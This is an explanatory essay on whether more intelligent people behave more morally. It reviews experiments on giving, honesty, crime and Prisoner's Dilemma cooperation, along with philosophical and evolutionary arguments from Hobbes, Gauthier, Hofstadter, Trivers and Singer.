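In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran dictator games in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. About two-thirds of the players kept everything, far more than in ordinary versions of the game. Many people who seem generous must therefore be thinking partly about what others will think of them. Intelligent people may be quicker to notice whether anybody is watching, so an experiment with imperfect anonymity could make them look either more or less generous than they are.

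Small stakes are another difficulty. Somebody who gives away £5 in a laboratory might not give away £5,000, though Andrea Larney and colleagues found in a 2019 meta-analysis that people gave only a slightly smaller share when the sums were larger. It probably matters more that the stranger in most of these games is another student who is no poorer than the giver. A student who keeps the £10 and later sends it to a famine appeal has arguably done more good than one who splits it.

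Some people also contribute to the pot because they haven't understood the rules. If intelligent players see sooner that keeping the money pays better, they will contribute less even if they care just as much about the others. Petrova mentions a theory that all generosity is a mistake of this kind, and that people give because they miscalculate the cost. The Swedish results count against that, because if it were true we would expect the least able men to give most often. When the same people play repeatedly, a selfish player also has to consider how the others will respond. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014) found that more intelligent groups cooperated more under those conditions.

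### Cheating and lying

Researchers have studied honesty separately from generosity, because people can be honest without being generous. In the 1920s the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat when the children thought nobody would know. In one test, teachers collected the children's answers, secretly had them copied, and handed them back the next day for the children to mark themselves. Answers that no longer matched the copies showed who had cheated. Other tests let children steal coins or exaggerate their results in a physical contest.

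Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent children cheated less on average. But a child who already knows the answers has less reason to change them, so the classroom tests did not tempt all the children equally. Honesty also varied with the situation. Children who copied answers did not necessarily steal, and the researchers concluded that there was hardly any such thing as a generally honest child. Roger Burton re-analysed their results in 1963 and found some consistency across the tests, but not much.

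Modern experiments try to tempt everybody equally. Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported let the soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average in a group shows that some of its members lied. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment reported lower numbers on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same link between ability and honesty among 156 civilians who rolled for cash.

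The soldiers' temptation to lie didn't depend on how much they knew, so this is better evidence than the classroom tests. It still doesn't show why the more able soldiers lied less. They may have had better army jobs to lose if anyone became suspicious, or they may have realised that a six looks less believable than a four. Half an hour of free time is also a small temptation compared with the chance to steal an elderly client's savings.

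Better reasoning can also lead people to start lying. In an experiment published in 2015, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues studied three-year-olds who had not yet learned to deceive an opponent in a hiding game, even though they lost sweets each time they told the truth. The researchers randomly chose some of the children for several sessions of training in what other people know and believe. These children began to mislead the opponent, while most of those given a different kind of training kept telling the truth. The children who lied did nothing wrong, since deceiving the opponent is the point of the game. But they had been honest partly because they didn't know how to deceive, and they used their better understanding of other minds to win sweets.

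### Violent crime

Criminals have lower intelligence test scores on average than other people, and the difference is larger for violent crime and repeat offenders. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) covers 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. It uses their enlistment test scores and all their convictions up to 2009 for offences such as assault, robbery, threats and homicide. It leaves out sexual offences, which may have different causes.

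Among men with a full brother in the study, 6.6 per cent had a conviction for violence. The convicted men scored on average 0.72 of a standard deviation lower on the test than the others. If we picked one man from each group at random, the one with no conviction would have the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. The correlation between test score and conviction across all the men is only about -.18, mainly because so few had a conviction.

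The link hardly changed when Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, living with a single mother and town size. It weakened more when they compared brothers. In their statistical model, the strength of the link was about .19 among unrelated men, .16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, .13 between half-brothers who grew up together and .10 between full brothers. Something brothers share, perhaps the way their parents treated them, therefore seems to affect both their test scores and their chances of a conviction.

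Some of this fall is an illusion caused by errors in the test. Suppose 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences in ability and 20 per cent is luck on the day. Full brothers' scores correlated at .49, so brothers share about 49 per cent of the variation, all of it real. Comparing brothers removes that shared part, leaving 31 per cent real variation and 20 per cent luck. Only about 61 per cent of what remains is real, down from 80, so the estimated link shrinks by about a quarter, from .19 to .14, even if upbringing has no effect. The observed figure was .10, so upbringing or something like it must explain the rest of the fall.

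The same problem should be worse in the study of twins' giving and voting, because twins' scores are usually more alike than other brothers'. Elinder and Erixson report that correcting for errors in the test made almost no difference, which is surprising if they allowed for this similarity.

A Swedish man of average ability had about a 5.5 per cent chance of a conviction for violence, and a man one standard deviation above him had about a 2.4 per cent chance. Using the estimate from full brothers raises the second figure to about 3.6 per cent. These figures are calculated from the model. Most men of low ability were never convicted of violence, and intelligence may not be the cause of the difference that remains after comparing brothers. Impulsiveness runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does, so the comparison would not remove its influence.

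Studies elsewhere in Scandinavia have found similar results. Galloway and Pudney's *Initiation into crime* used Norwegian records and found that more able young men were less likely to face a first criminal charge, even after allowing for events such as their parents' divorce. Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* describes a Swedish study in which thinking clearly, handling stress and cooperating well seemed to help people avoid crime when a parent had a criminal record.

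### Harms that the courts miss

A criminal record is an imperfect measure of moral character. When a reader of a philosophy website suggested that low IQs in prison show a link between intelligence and morality, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) gave three reasons for doubt. Much selfish and damaging behaviour in business and politics is legal, and intelligent people probably do more than their share of it. Intelligent criminals are better at avoiding arrest and conviction. Some prisoners are innocent, and this is probably more common among those with little intelligence or education.

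The third reason is unlikely to explain much of the Swedish result, because that would require a very large share of the convicted men to be innocent. The second probably explains some of it. Frisell and colleagues think less able offenders are easier to identify, are less deceptive and do worse under questioning. However, people with lower scores also admit to more offences when researchers ask them in confidence. In 1988 Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared teenagers in New Zealand who had police records with others who admitted to similar offences but had never been caught. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored below teenagers who had not broken the law. The more intelligent offenders do not seem to have been much better at escaping the police, though hiding a fraud for fifteen years takes more skill than avoiding arrest for shoplifting.

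Pogge's first reason is the hardest to answer, because no register lists harmful acts that are legal. A man who punches a stranger outside a bar is convicted of assault. An executive who hides evidence that his company's product causes cancer may never appear in court, although he has hurt far more people. The executive probably had to do well at school and university to get his job, so people with low test scores rarely have the chance to cause this kind of harm.

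The amount of harm may therefore rise with intelligence even if the number of wrongdoers falls. Suppose that 3 in every 100 men of low ability seriously hurt people, with two victims each, and that only 1 in every 100 men of high ability does so, but he runs a company and has 50 victims. Then every 100 men of low ability have 6 victims in total, and every 100 men of high ability have 50. These numbers are invented, but the crime records don't rule out similar ones.

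Pogge suggests that intelligent people may be better at being immoral, including at deceiving themselves about it. But the executive may not be a worse man than the one outside the bar, who might have hidden the same evidence if he had run a company. To compare their characters, researchers would have to give people of different ability the same chance to do harm. Ruffle and Tobol's soldiers all had the same chance to lie, but all they could gain was getting home a little earlier.

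## Intelligence and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Experimenters can give people of different ability the same chance to exploit each other by having them play a game for money. The game they use most often is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker made up to explain it, in which the police question two prisoners separately. Each will get a shorter sentence if he informs on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

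### Why defecting pays in a single round

In the laboratory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in the table come from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), a working paper whose final version came out in 2019. The payoffs are in points, which the players later exchanged for cash.

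| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 each | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
| **You defect** | You get 50, partner gets 12 | 25 each |

If your partner cooperates, you get 48 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. If he defects, you get 12 by cooperating and 25 by defecting. You score higher by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating. Yet two players who reason this way end up with 25 points each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

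This reasoning assumes that players care only about their own points. Someone who cared even a tenth as much about his partner's points as his own would cooperate if he expected his partner to, because by defecting he would gain only 2 points while his partner lost 36. If he expected his partner to defect, he would give up 13 points by cooperating and his partner would gain 25, so he would cooperate only if he cared more than half as much about his partner's points as his own. Cooperating in a single round can therefore be a sign of kindness, but a fairly kind person might still defect because he expects strangers to defect.

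### Why cooperating can pay when the game continues

Even selfish players have a reason to cooperate if they will meet again, because a partner can punish them later for defecting. But they must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. Experimenters usually avoid this by letting chance end the game. A game lasts four rounds on average if the continuation probability (the chance, after each round, that another follows) is .75, and two rounds if it is .5.

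Suppose that players choose between two strategies. A conditional cooperator cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game, while an unconditional defector defects in every round. If the probability of another round is always .75, the game lasts four rounds on average. Two conditional cooperators then earn 48 points each per round, for a total of 192 each. An unconditional defector playing against a conditional cooperator earns 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, for a total of 125. The other totals are calculated in the same way.

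| Continuation probability | Your strategy | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | Cooperate conditionally | 192 | 87 |
| .75 | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| .5 | Cooperate conditionally | 96 | 37 |
| .5 | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

Which strategy is better depends on how likely the partner is to be a conditional cooperator. Call that probability p. At .75, conditional cooperation earns more on average when

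192p + 87(1 − p) > 125p + 100(1 − p)

which simplifies to 67p > 13(1 − p), or p > 13/80. A player should therefore cooperate if he thinks there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that his partner will do the same. At .5 the condition is 21p > 13(1 − p), so p has to be above 13/34, or about 38 per cent. In both cases, cooperating with a defector costs 13 points, because a conditional cooperator makes that mistake only once. But a longer game makes it much more expensive to lose a good partner.

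The American political scientist Robert Axelrod tested a wider range of strategies around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play one another in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It was also the shortest program. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first.

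Several of the losing programs were more ingenious than tit-for-tat. Some defected occasionally to test whether their partner would retaliate, and the retaliation lost them more points than they had gained. Tit-for-tat never outscored its partner in any single match, but it did well with so many partners that it had the highest total. It would not win in every setting. Among players who always defect, it loses by a little to each of them. And if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they will keep retaliating in turn.

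### Sorting players by ability

In 2008 the economist Garett Jones collected 36 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments run at American universities since 1959. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average SAT score. The SAT is an admissions test that correlates strongly with intelligence. But Jones had only the averages for each university, not the players' own scores. Students at selective universities also tend to come from richer families, and they may have more reason to trust each other.

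Proto and colleagues tested the intelligence of students at the University of Warwick with pattern-completion problems. Two days later, the students returned to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 75% chance after each round that the game would continue. The researchers put students who had scored above the median in separate sessions from those who had scored below it, without telling them why. Each student played successive games for 45 minutes, each with a new partner.

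In the first few games, the two groups cooperated about equally often. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers' stayed near 40 per cent. The researchers estimate that 4 per cent of the high scorers always defected in the last five games, compared with 44 per cent of the low scorers.

The low scorers who always defected were hurting themselves as well as their partners. More than half of their group used strategies like conditional cooperation, well above the 16 per cent at which it starts to earn more than always defecting. Given how the group was playing, someone who always defected could expect about 29 points a round, and a conditional cooperator about 36.

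The high scorers do not seem to have cooperated because they were kinder. We would expect kinder players to cooperate more from the start and to keep doing so when it paid less. Other students played with a continuation probability of .5, which made cooperation less profitable, and cooperation stayed low in both groups except in one of the four high-scoring sessions, where it rose. The researchers treated that session as an anomaly, but excluding it removes a quarter of the high-scoring sessions, so it is safer to say that they found no reliable gap at .5 than that there was none.

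The researchers also asked players whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. High and low scorers gave similar answers. Two survey questions are weak evidence about motives, but the answers don't support the idea that the more intelligent students had higher moral standards.

The clearest difference between higher and lower scorers came after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Nearly everyone cooperated again, but lower scorers were more likely to defect. Defecting gained them 2 points but usually ended the cooperation. These defections were rare, but their effects built up because players who had met a defector became less willing to cooperate with the next partner.

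Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to follow it. This is rather like Aristotle's account of weakness of will. Another part of the experiment supports the comparison. In a game called the Stag Hunt, a player who breaks off successful cooperation loses points immediately, so he has no temptation to do it. High and low scorers cooperated equally often in that game and continued to do so.

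The researchers sorted other students by personality. Those who scored high on agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust, were about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game, but the less agreeable students largely caught up with experience. In these experiments, intelligence did more than agreeableness to help people keep cooperating.

### Mixing players, and telling them who is cleverer

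In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), 214 people in Heidelberg played the same game, some grouped with people of similar intelligence and others in mixed groups. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups again began with similar rates of cooperation and then diverged, but this time the low scorers also learned to cooperate more, though more slowly than the high scorers. In the first 20 games, the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 per cent less often than the mixed groups.

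Low scorers did better when they played with high scorers, from whom they seem to have learned. High scorers did slightly worse in mixed groups, and were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players make more mistakes in carrying out their strategies. When mistakes are common, a player who forgives easily keeps losing points, so harsher strategies score higher. An intelligent person may therefore be patient with other intelligent people and severe with people who find the game difficult, without any change in character.

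Players in those experiments did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) had 100 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and showed half of them their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored. This cut the odds of a player opening with cooperation by about 70 per cent. By the tenth game, the two groups differed by about 15 percentage points.

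The higher scorer in each pair was mainly responsible for the drop in cooperation. Lower scorers hardly changed how they played, and the odds that they would cooperate in the first round while their partner defected, leaving them with only 12 points, rose by about 80 per cent. High scorers may have been trying to exploit partners they thought were easy targets, or to protect themselves from partners they expected to defect. The published version (2024) favours the second explanation, that high scorers trusted less able partners less. High scorers did not earn significantly more, and in later games they went back to cooperating about as often as players who had not seen the scores.

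Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which two players earn nothing unless they agree on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. When a player's preferred outcome was worth 48 points to him and the other was worth 25, higher scorers who knew their partner's score pushed harder for the outcome they preferred. But when the other outcome was worth only 12, they gave way more often. The researchers suggest that players used the difference in ability to decide who should get the larger share, perhaps to compensate the less able player. If so, knowing that a partner is less able can lead intelligent people to take advantage of him in one situation and make allowances for him in another.

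### When the players will never meet again

A single anonymous round is a better test of kindness, because cooperating cannot bring a later reward. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play one round with someone they never met. Of those who scored lower on a reasoning test, 53 per cent cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of those who scored higher. With so few people, chance could produce a gap of this size, although the link between reasoning and cooperation was statistically significant when the researchers used exact scores.

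The researchers think that more intelligent people better understand that the game is anonymous and that nobody can punish them. Half the players made their choice in front of a video of a man who appeared to be playing the same game and sometimes looked into the camera. They cooperated more often than players facing a blank screen (56 per cent against 35), even though the man could not see them. The video seemed to affect only players with lower intelligence scores, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference. If the researchers' explanation is right, some people who seem kind in a single round are acting as though someone were watching.

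A larger study suggests the opposite. In 2009 Stephen Burks and colleagues tested about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. In their version of the game, one player decided whether to send money to another, the experimenters doubled it, and the second player decided how much to send back. Proto and colleagues note that more intelligent trainees sent more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to partners who had sent money and less to those who had not.

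The trainees who went first may have sent money only as a gamble. According to Kanazawa and Fontaine, the link between intelligence and sending money was no longer significant once Burks and colleagues took account of how willing people were to take risks. Willingness to take risks can't explain why those who went second sent money back, because they had nothing to gain by it. Their repayments look like fairness or gratitude. This is some of the best evidence that intelligence can go with decency that brings no financial gain, at least towards people who have been generous first.

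The two studies differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. The truckers varied much more in ability and background than the London students, and those who went second knew that their partner had already taken a risk for them. Defecting is easier to excuse when the other player may be about to defect too than when he has already trusted you with his money.

Surveys also suggest that intelligent people are more trusting. In 2010 Patrick Sturgis and colleagues found that British people who had scored higher on intelligence tests as children were more likely to say as adults that most people can be trusted. In 2014 Noah Carl and Francesco Billari found a similar link between vocabulary and trust in American surveys. Intelligent people may be better at judging whom to trust, or they may live among more trustworthy people. A man who grew up in a poor and violent neighbourhood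 may have learned that fewer than one in six strangers will cooperate. If he is right about the people he meets, he should defect even in a long game, and his distrust does not show that he is stupid or bad.

### Whether people cooperate by instinct

If intelligent people defect in a single round because they have worked out that they gain by it, perhaps everyone would cooperate more if they thought less. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued for this in 2012. In their public goods game, people who had to decide within ten seconds put more into the shared pot than people who had to wait. Rand's explanation is that people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, but when they stop to think, some realise that this particular stranger can't return the favour.

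In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published an attempt to repeat the experiment in 21 laboratories. Among all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is effectively no difference. When the researchers left out people who had broken the time limits, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. But the two groups were then no longer comparable, because this exclusion removes slow or confused people from the hurried group and not from the other.

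Meta-analyses have not settled whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand combined 67 studies in 2016 and found about 17 per cent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged people to rely on intuition, but only in games where cooperating could never pay. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, with no clear effect left when they excluded six experiments that told people to follow their emotions. Such instructions may also hint at what the experimenter hopes to see.

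It therefore seems unlikely that thinking itself makes people much more selfish. None of these experiments compared more and less intelligent people. Both can decide on impulse, or think for a long time and reach a kind conclusion.

### Whether cooperation is goodness or prudence

Apart from the truckers who repaid a stranger, most of the intelligent players who cooperated also earned more money by doing so. A perfectly selfish person who understood the repeated game would have behaved the same way. Philosophers have long argued about how much of morality such a person could arrive at by calculation, and whether he would then be good.

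Thomas Hobbes took up this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined a "Foole" who says that there is no such thing as justice, and that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that people survive only by joining with others for protection, and nobody who understood what the Foole was like would let him join. He could stay in a group only if its other members were mistaken about him, and it would be unwise to stake his life on that, even if he happened to get away with it.

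The reply works well for a repeated game in which each player sees what the other has done. Its main weakness is that many real betrayals are secret. If your partner never discovers that you have defected, he keeps cooperating, and you get 50 points every round instead of 48. The solicitor still has his client's trust. Hobbes could say that the solicitor is running a terrible risk, and often he would be right, but a careful thief may judge correctly that his client never reads her statements. The more intelligent the thief is, the better he will be at telling such cases from the dangerous ones.

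Kant thought that good laws could solve the problem even for people with no conscience. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he claimed that a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent. Each devil would want laws to protect him but would secretly want to exempt himself from them. They could design a constitution that set these selfish wishes against one another, so that in public they behaved as if they had no bad intentions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, players could agree to fine every defector more than 13 points. Each player would then score higher by cooperating, whatever the other player did.

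But devils would also have to collect the fines. A devil who worked as a judge would take a bribe worth more than his salary, and a devil sent to watch him would ask for a share. The state could reward officials for exposing one another, and real governments do something like this. Such a system still seems unlikely to survive if nobody in it cares about doing the job honestly. Even if it did survive, Kant thought it would make the devils good citizens without giving them a good will.

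The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a rational person would keep his agreements even when he could gain by breaking them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he distinguished two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits him most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone he expects to cooperate, even though defecting would get him 2 more points, and defects on everyone else. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better overall because others can often recognise them and are willing to deal with them.

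His argument depends on how well people can judge character. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward ones. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise both defect. If a constrained maximiser wrongly trusts a straightforward one 40 per cent of the time, then in a single round with the payoffs above, the constrained maximiser earns 31.6 points on average and the straightforward one 30. If that error rate rises to 60 per cent, the constrained maximiser earns 30.3 and the straightforward one 32.5. Someone clever enough to fake an honest character might therefore do best of all.

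Most critics have focused on another step. Even if I benefit from having a disposition, it may not be rational to act on it. Once my partner has decided to trust me, I still get more by defecting. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to do what it requires. Parfit thought this was a mistake. Someone might benefit from becoming the kind of person who always carries out his threats, because others would then give in to him. But if he threatened to blow up himself and a victim, and the victim refused to give in, it would be crazy to set off the bomb.

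Gauthier's theory also leaves out some of the people we seem to owe the most. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people who can offer something in return, and Gauthier accepted that this kind of morality does not cover animals or people with very severe disabilities. If a care home resident can neither help nor harm the owner, the theory gives him no reason to treat her well, though he may have other reasons to do so.

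In 1983, the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter offered an argument for cooperation that does not rely on reputation. If two players are perfectly rational and know this about each other, they will reason in the same way, because they face the same problem, and make the same choice. Either both will cooperate or both will defect, and both do better if they cooperate. Hofstadter called this kind of thinking superrationality.

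The usual objection is that my choice has no effect on my partner's. He has already decided, or will decide without knowing what I did, and whatever he chooses, I get more by defecting. Hofstadter's defenders reply that my choice is still evidence about his. With the payoffs above, if my partner matches my choice with probability m, I can expect 48m + 12(1 − m) points if I cooperate and 25m + 50(1 − m) if I defect. Cooperating gives the higher expected score when m is above about 62 per cent. Decision theorists still disagree about whether I should count this kind of evidence when my choice does not affect his.

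Few real people are that much alike, even if they are very intelligent. Hofstadter wrote to 20 of his friends, many of them scientists or other academics, and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect against all the others. Fourteen defected. Each defector would have earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Superrationality also gives no reason to cooperate with someone who thinks differently. The high scorers in Heidelberg and Frankfurt who defected on partners they knew to be less able could have accepted Hofstadter's whole argument and still defected.

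## Evolutionary accounts of intelligence and morality

The truck drivers who repaid a stranger gained nothing by it. They probably did it because it felt fair, and are unlikely to have worked out a philosophical argument for it. Biologists have tried to explain why humans have such feelings when natural selection seems to favor animals that keep what they have. Intelligence plays a large part in some of these explanations and little part in others.

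### Helping relatives and returning favours

Blackbirds call out when they see a hawk overhead, which warns the flock but makes the caller easier to find. Dolphins hold an injured companion up to the surface so that it can breathe, sometimes for hours. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, gives these and other examples of animals that put themselves at a disadvantage to help others. If hawks eat callers more often than they eat silent birds, callers should leave fewer offspring and the habit should die out.

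In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such a habit can spread. A bird's relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes birds call can become more common if it saves enough copies of itself in other birds. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when

rB > C

C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the animal it helps, both counted in offspring. Here r means relatedness, not correlation. It is roughly the chance that the animal being helped has inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a shared ancestor. This chance is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

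Suppose that a bird that calls has 0.2 fewer offspring on average, because calling sometimes attracts the hawk, and that each bird in earshot has 0.6 more. If a sister is nearby, rB is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so selection favours calling. If only a cousin is nearby, rB is 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075, so selection favours silence. With three cousins nearby, the total is 0.225, which is just enough for selection to favour calling.

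Birds don't have to calculate Hamilton's rule to act in line with it. Worker bees spend their lives raising their mother's offspring instead of their own, even though they have tiny brains. The rule may explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't explain kindness to strangers.

Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, showed how selection could favour helping an unrelated animal that may later help in return. A vampire bat that has fed well loses little by bringing up some blood for a hungry companion, which might otherwise starve within about three days.

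As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, returning favours is better than cheating only if the partners are likely enough to meet again. Suppose a favour takes 2 units from the giver and gives 10 to the receiver. Two animals that do each other one favour per round each gain 8 units per round, while a cheat gains 10 units once. If the probability of another round is w, the partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so returning favours is better when 8/(1 − w) > 10, or w > 0.2. In general, w has to be greater than the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain.

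This kind of exchange demands more mental ability than helping a sister. An animal has to recognise its partners, remember what each has done, and notice when one gives back less than it received. Trivers explained human friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion and some aspects of guilt as adaptations that regulate the exchange of favours. A man whose colleague helps him move house usually feels grateful and wants to help her in return, without calculating what he might need from her later. Trivers explained some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy in the same way, since people may forgive someone who is good at pretending to be sorry.

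Some evidence suggests that spotting cheats does not depend much on general intelligence. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox showed students four cards, each representing a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The students had to decide which cards to turn over to check for under-age drinking. About three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but hardly anyone solved a version with the same logic that used letters and numbers. Stanovich and West reported in 1998 that more intelligent students did better on abstract versions but no better on the drinking problem.

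The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that people find such problems easy because the human mind evolved to detect cheats. But people also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where nobody is cheating. The skill may therefore apply more broadly to rules about what people must do.

Some animals show a simpler kind of reciprocity. In 2007 Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky found that rats were more likely to pull food within a stranger's reach if other rats had recently done the same for them. To do this, a rat only has to remember how its last encounter went.

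### Intelligence for outwitting and for cooperating

*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) reports that the brain accounts for about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's oxygen and 25 per cent of its glucose. Large brains must have brought benefits large enough to make up for the energy they use. The social intelligence hypothesis is that the main benefit came from dealing with other members of one's own species.

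According to one form of the hypothesis, intelligence evolved for outwitting others. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, who called this "Machiavellian intelligence", described a young baboon that watched an adult female dig up a root, then screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother chased the other female away, and he ate the root. In 2004 Byrne and Nadia Corp found that primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceive each other more often.

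In the other form, intelligence evolved for working together. *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (dos Santos and West, 2018) suggests that early humans first cooperated because the benefits went to their relatives. Better thinking then made cooperation more productive, until it was worthwhile even in large groups of unrelated people. For example, hunters who can plan an ambush gain more from hunting together than hunters who can only chase the same deer.

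The two forms are hard to separate, because cooperation gives cheats something to exploit. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) found that primates that cooperate in more ways also deceive more. The whole hypothesis may also be wrong, or at least incomplete. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because finding ripe fruit takes more thought.

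If the cooperative form is right, it explains why humans in general have both large brains and moral feelings, but it does not follow that cleverer people are kinder. Human cooperation depends heavily on language, for instance, but nearly everyone learns to talk, so the ability to talk does little to distinguish kind people from unkind ones. Selection could have raised intelligence and sympathy together in our ancestors without making either depend on the other in people alive today.

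### What a simulation can show

McNally and colleagues tested whether cooperation could in principle favour intelligence. They simulated populations of 50 simple neural networks, each with up to 10 processing nodes and up to 10 memory nodes. Each network received its own and its partner's payoffs from the last round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. A network with no nodes of either kind could only cooperate every time or defect every time.

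In each generation, every network played a repeated game against every other. Networks with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited the network with random changes. The researchers measured a network's intelligence by its number of nodes and deducted a penalty for each node, because a real brain uses energy. They ran this for 50,000 generations, ten times with a Prisoner's Dilemma and ten times with a snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to clear the road but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

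Strategies similar to tit-for-tat evolved without anyone programming them in, and many of them depended on several previous rounds. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. Complex strategies also tended to favour further complexity, since a network could gain by outwitting the others. Some networks cooperated at first, then switched to defecting.

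More intelligent populations were not reliably more cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average (a rank correlation of -.23). In the snowdrift game they cooperated very slightly more (.01), a correlation that was statistically significant because so many generations were compared. In both games, cooperation varied more widely when the networks were larger. Networks that retaliated against defectors made cooperation profitable, which allowed simpler networks that always cooperated to spread. Defectors and other less cooperative strategies then exploited these simpler networks, and cooperation fell again.

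*Scientists show how social interaction and teamwork lead to human intelligence* (2012), a press release about the study, called the result proof that cooperation can drive the evolution of intelligence. The simulation shows this only under the assumptions its designers chose, and it cannot show that our ancestors went through the same process. McNally and colleagues note that each population played just one game and had no other social interactions, and that their measure of intelligence covers the potential for complex behaviour, not its "wisdom". The networks also have no motives, so nothing in the model corresponds to kindness.

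### Singer's expanding circle

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that intelligence did more than help people compete or cooperate, because reasoning led them to conclusions that evolution had not prepared them for. He compares it to an escalator: someone who steps on may have to travel much further than he intended. People probably learned to count because it was useful, and counting eventually led to square roots and irrational numbers, which had done nothing for their ancestors' survival. Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way:

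1. Our ancestors evolved to help their relatives and return favours. They later evolved the ability to reason, because it helped them survive.
2. Once they could talk, they could ask each other to justify what they did. Someone who took another person's nuts had to give a reason that the whole group could accept, and "because I gain by it" would not do.
3. Reasoning of this kind leads people to give equal weight to the interests of everyone in the group.
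4. A person who accepts that his own interests do not matter more just because they are his cannot consistently claim that his society's interests matter more just because it is his. He should extend equal concern to all human beings.
5. The same reasoning applies to any creature that can feel pleasure or pain, so he should include most animals.

Singer accepts that he has no hard evidence for the early history, since ideas leave no fossils. The first step is plausible, but the comparison with mathematics holds only in part. Mathematicians can prove their results to anyone who accepts the starting points, whereas people who reason carefully about ethics still disagree.

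The second step requires only that a justification sound impartial. Singer's own example is a warrior who says that good fighters deserve more nuts. This is impartial in form, since it would apply to anyone who fought as well, but he may believe it only because he is a good fighter. A cleverer warrior could find a better excuse. In 2011 Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. If so, people should be good at finding reasons for their own side and at spotting flaws in other people's reasons, which fits the evidence on own-side bias.

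People also only have to justify themselves to those who can demand it. Singer quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold on Odysseus, who hanged a dozen slave girls when he came home from Troy. He owed them no explanation, because they were his property.

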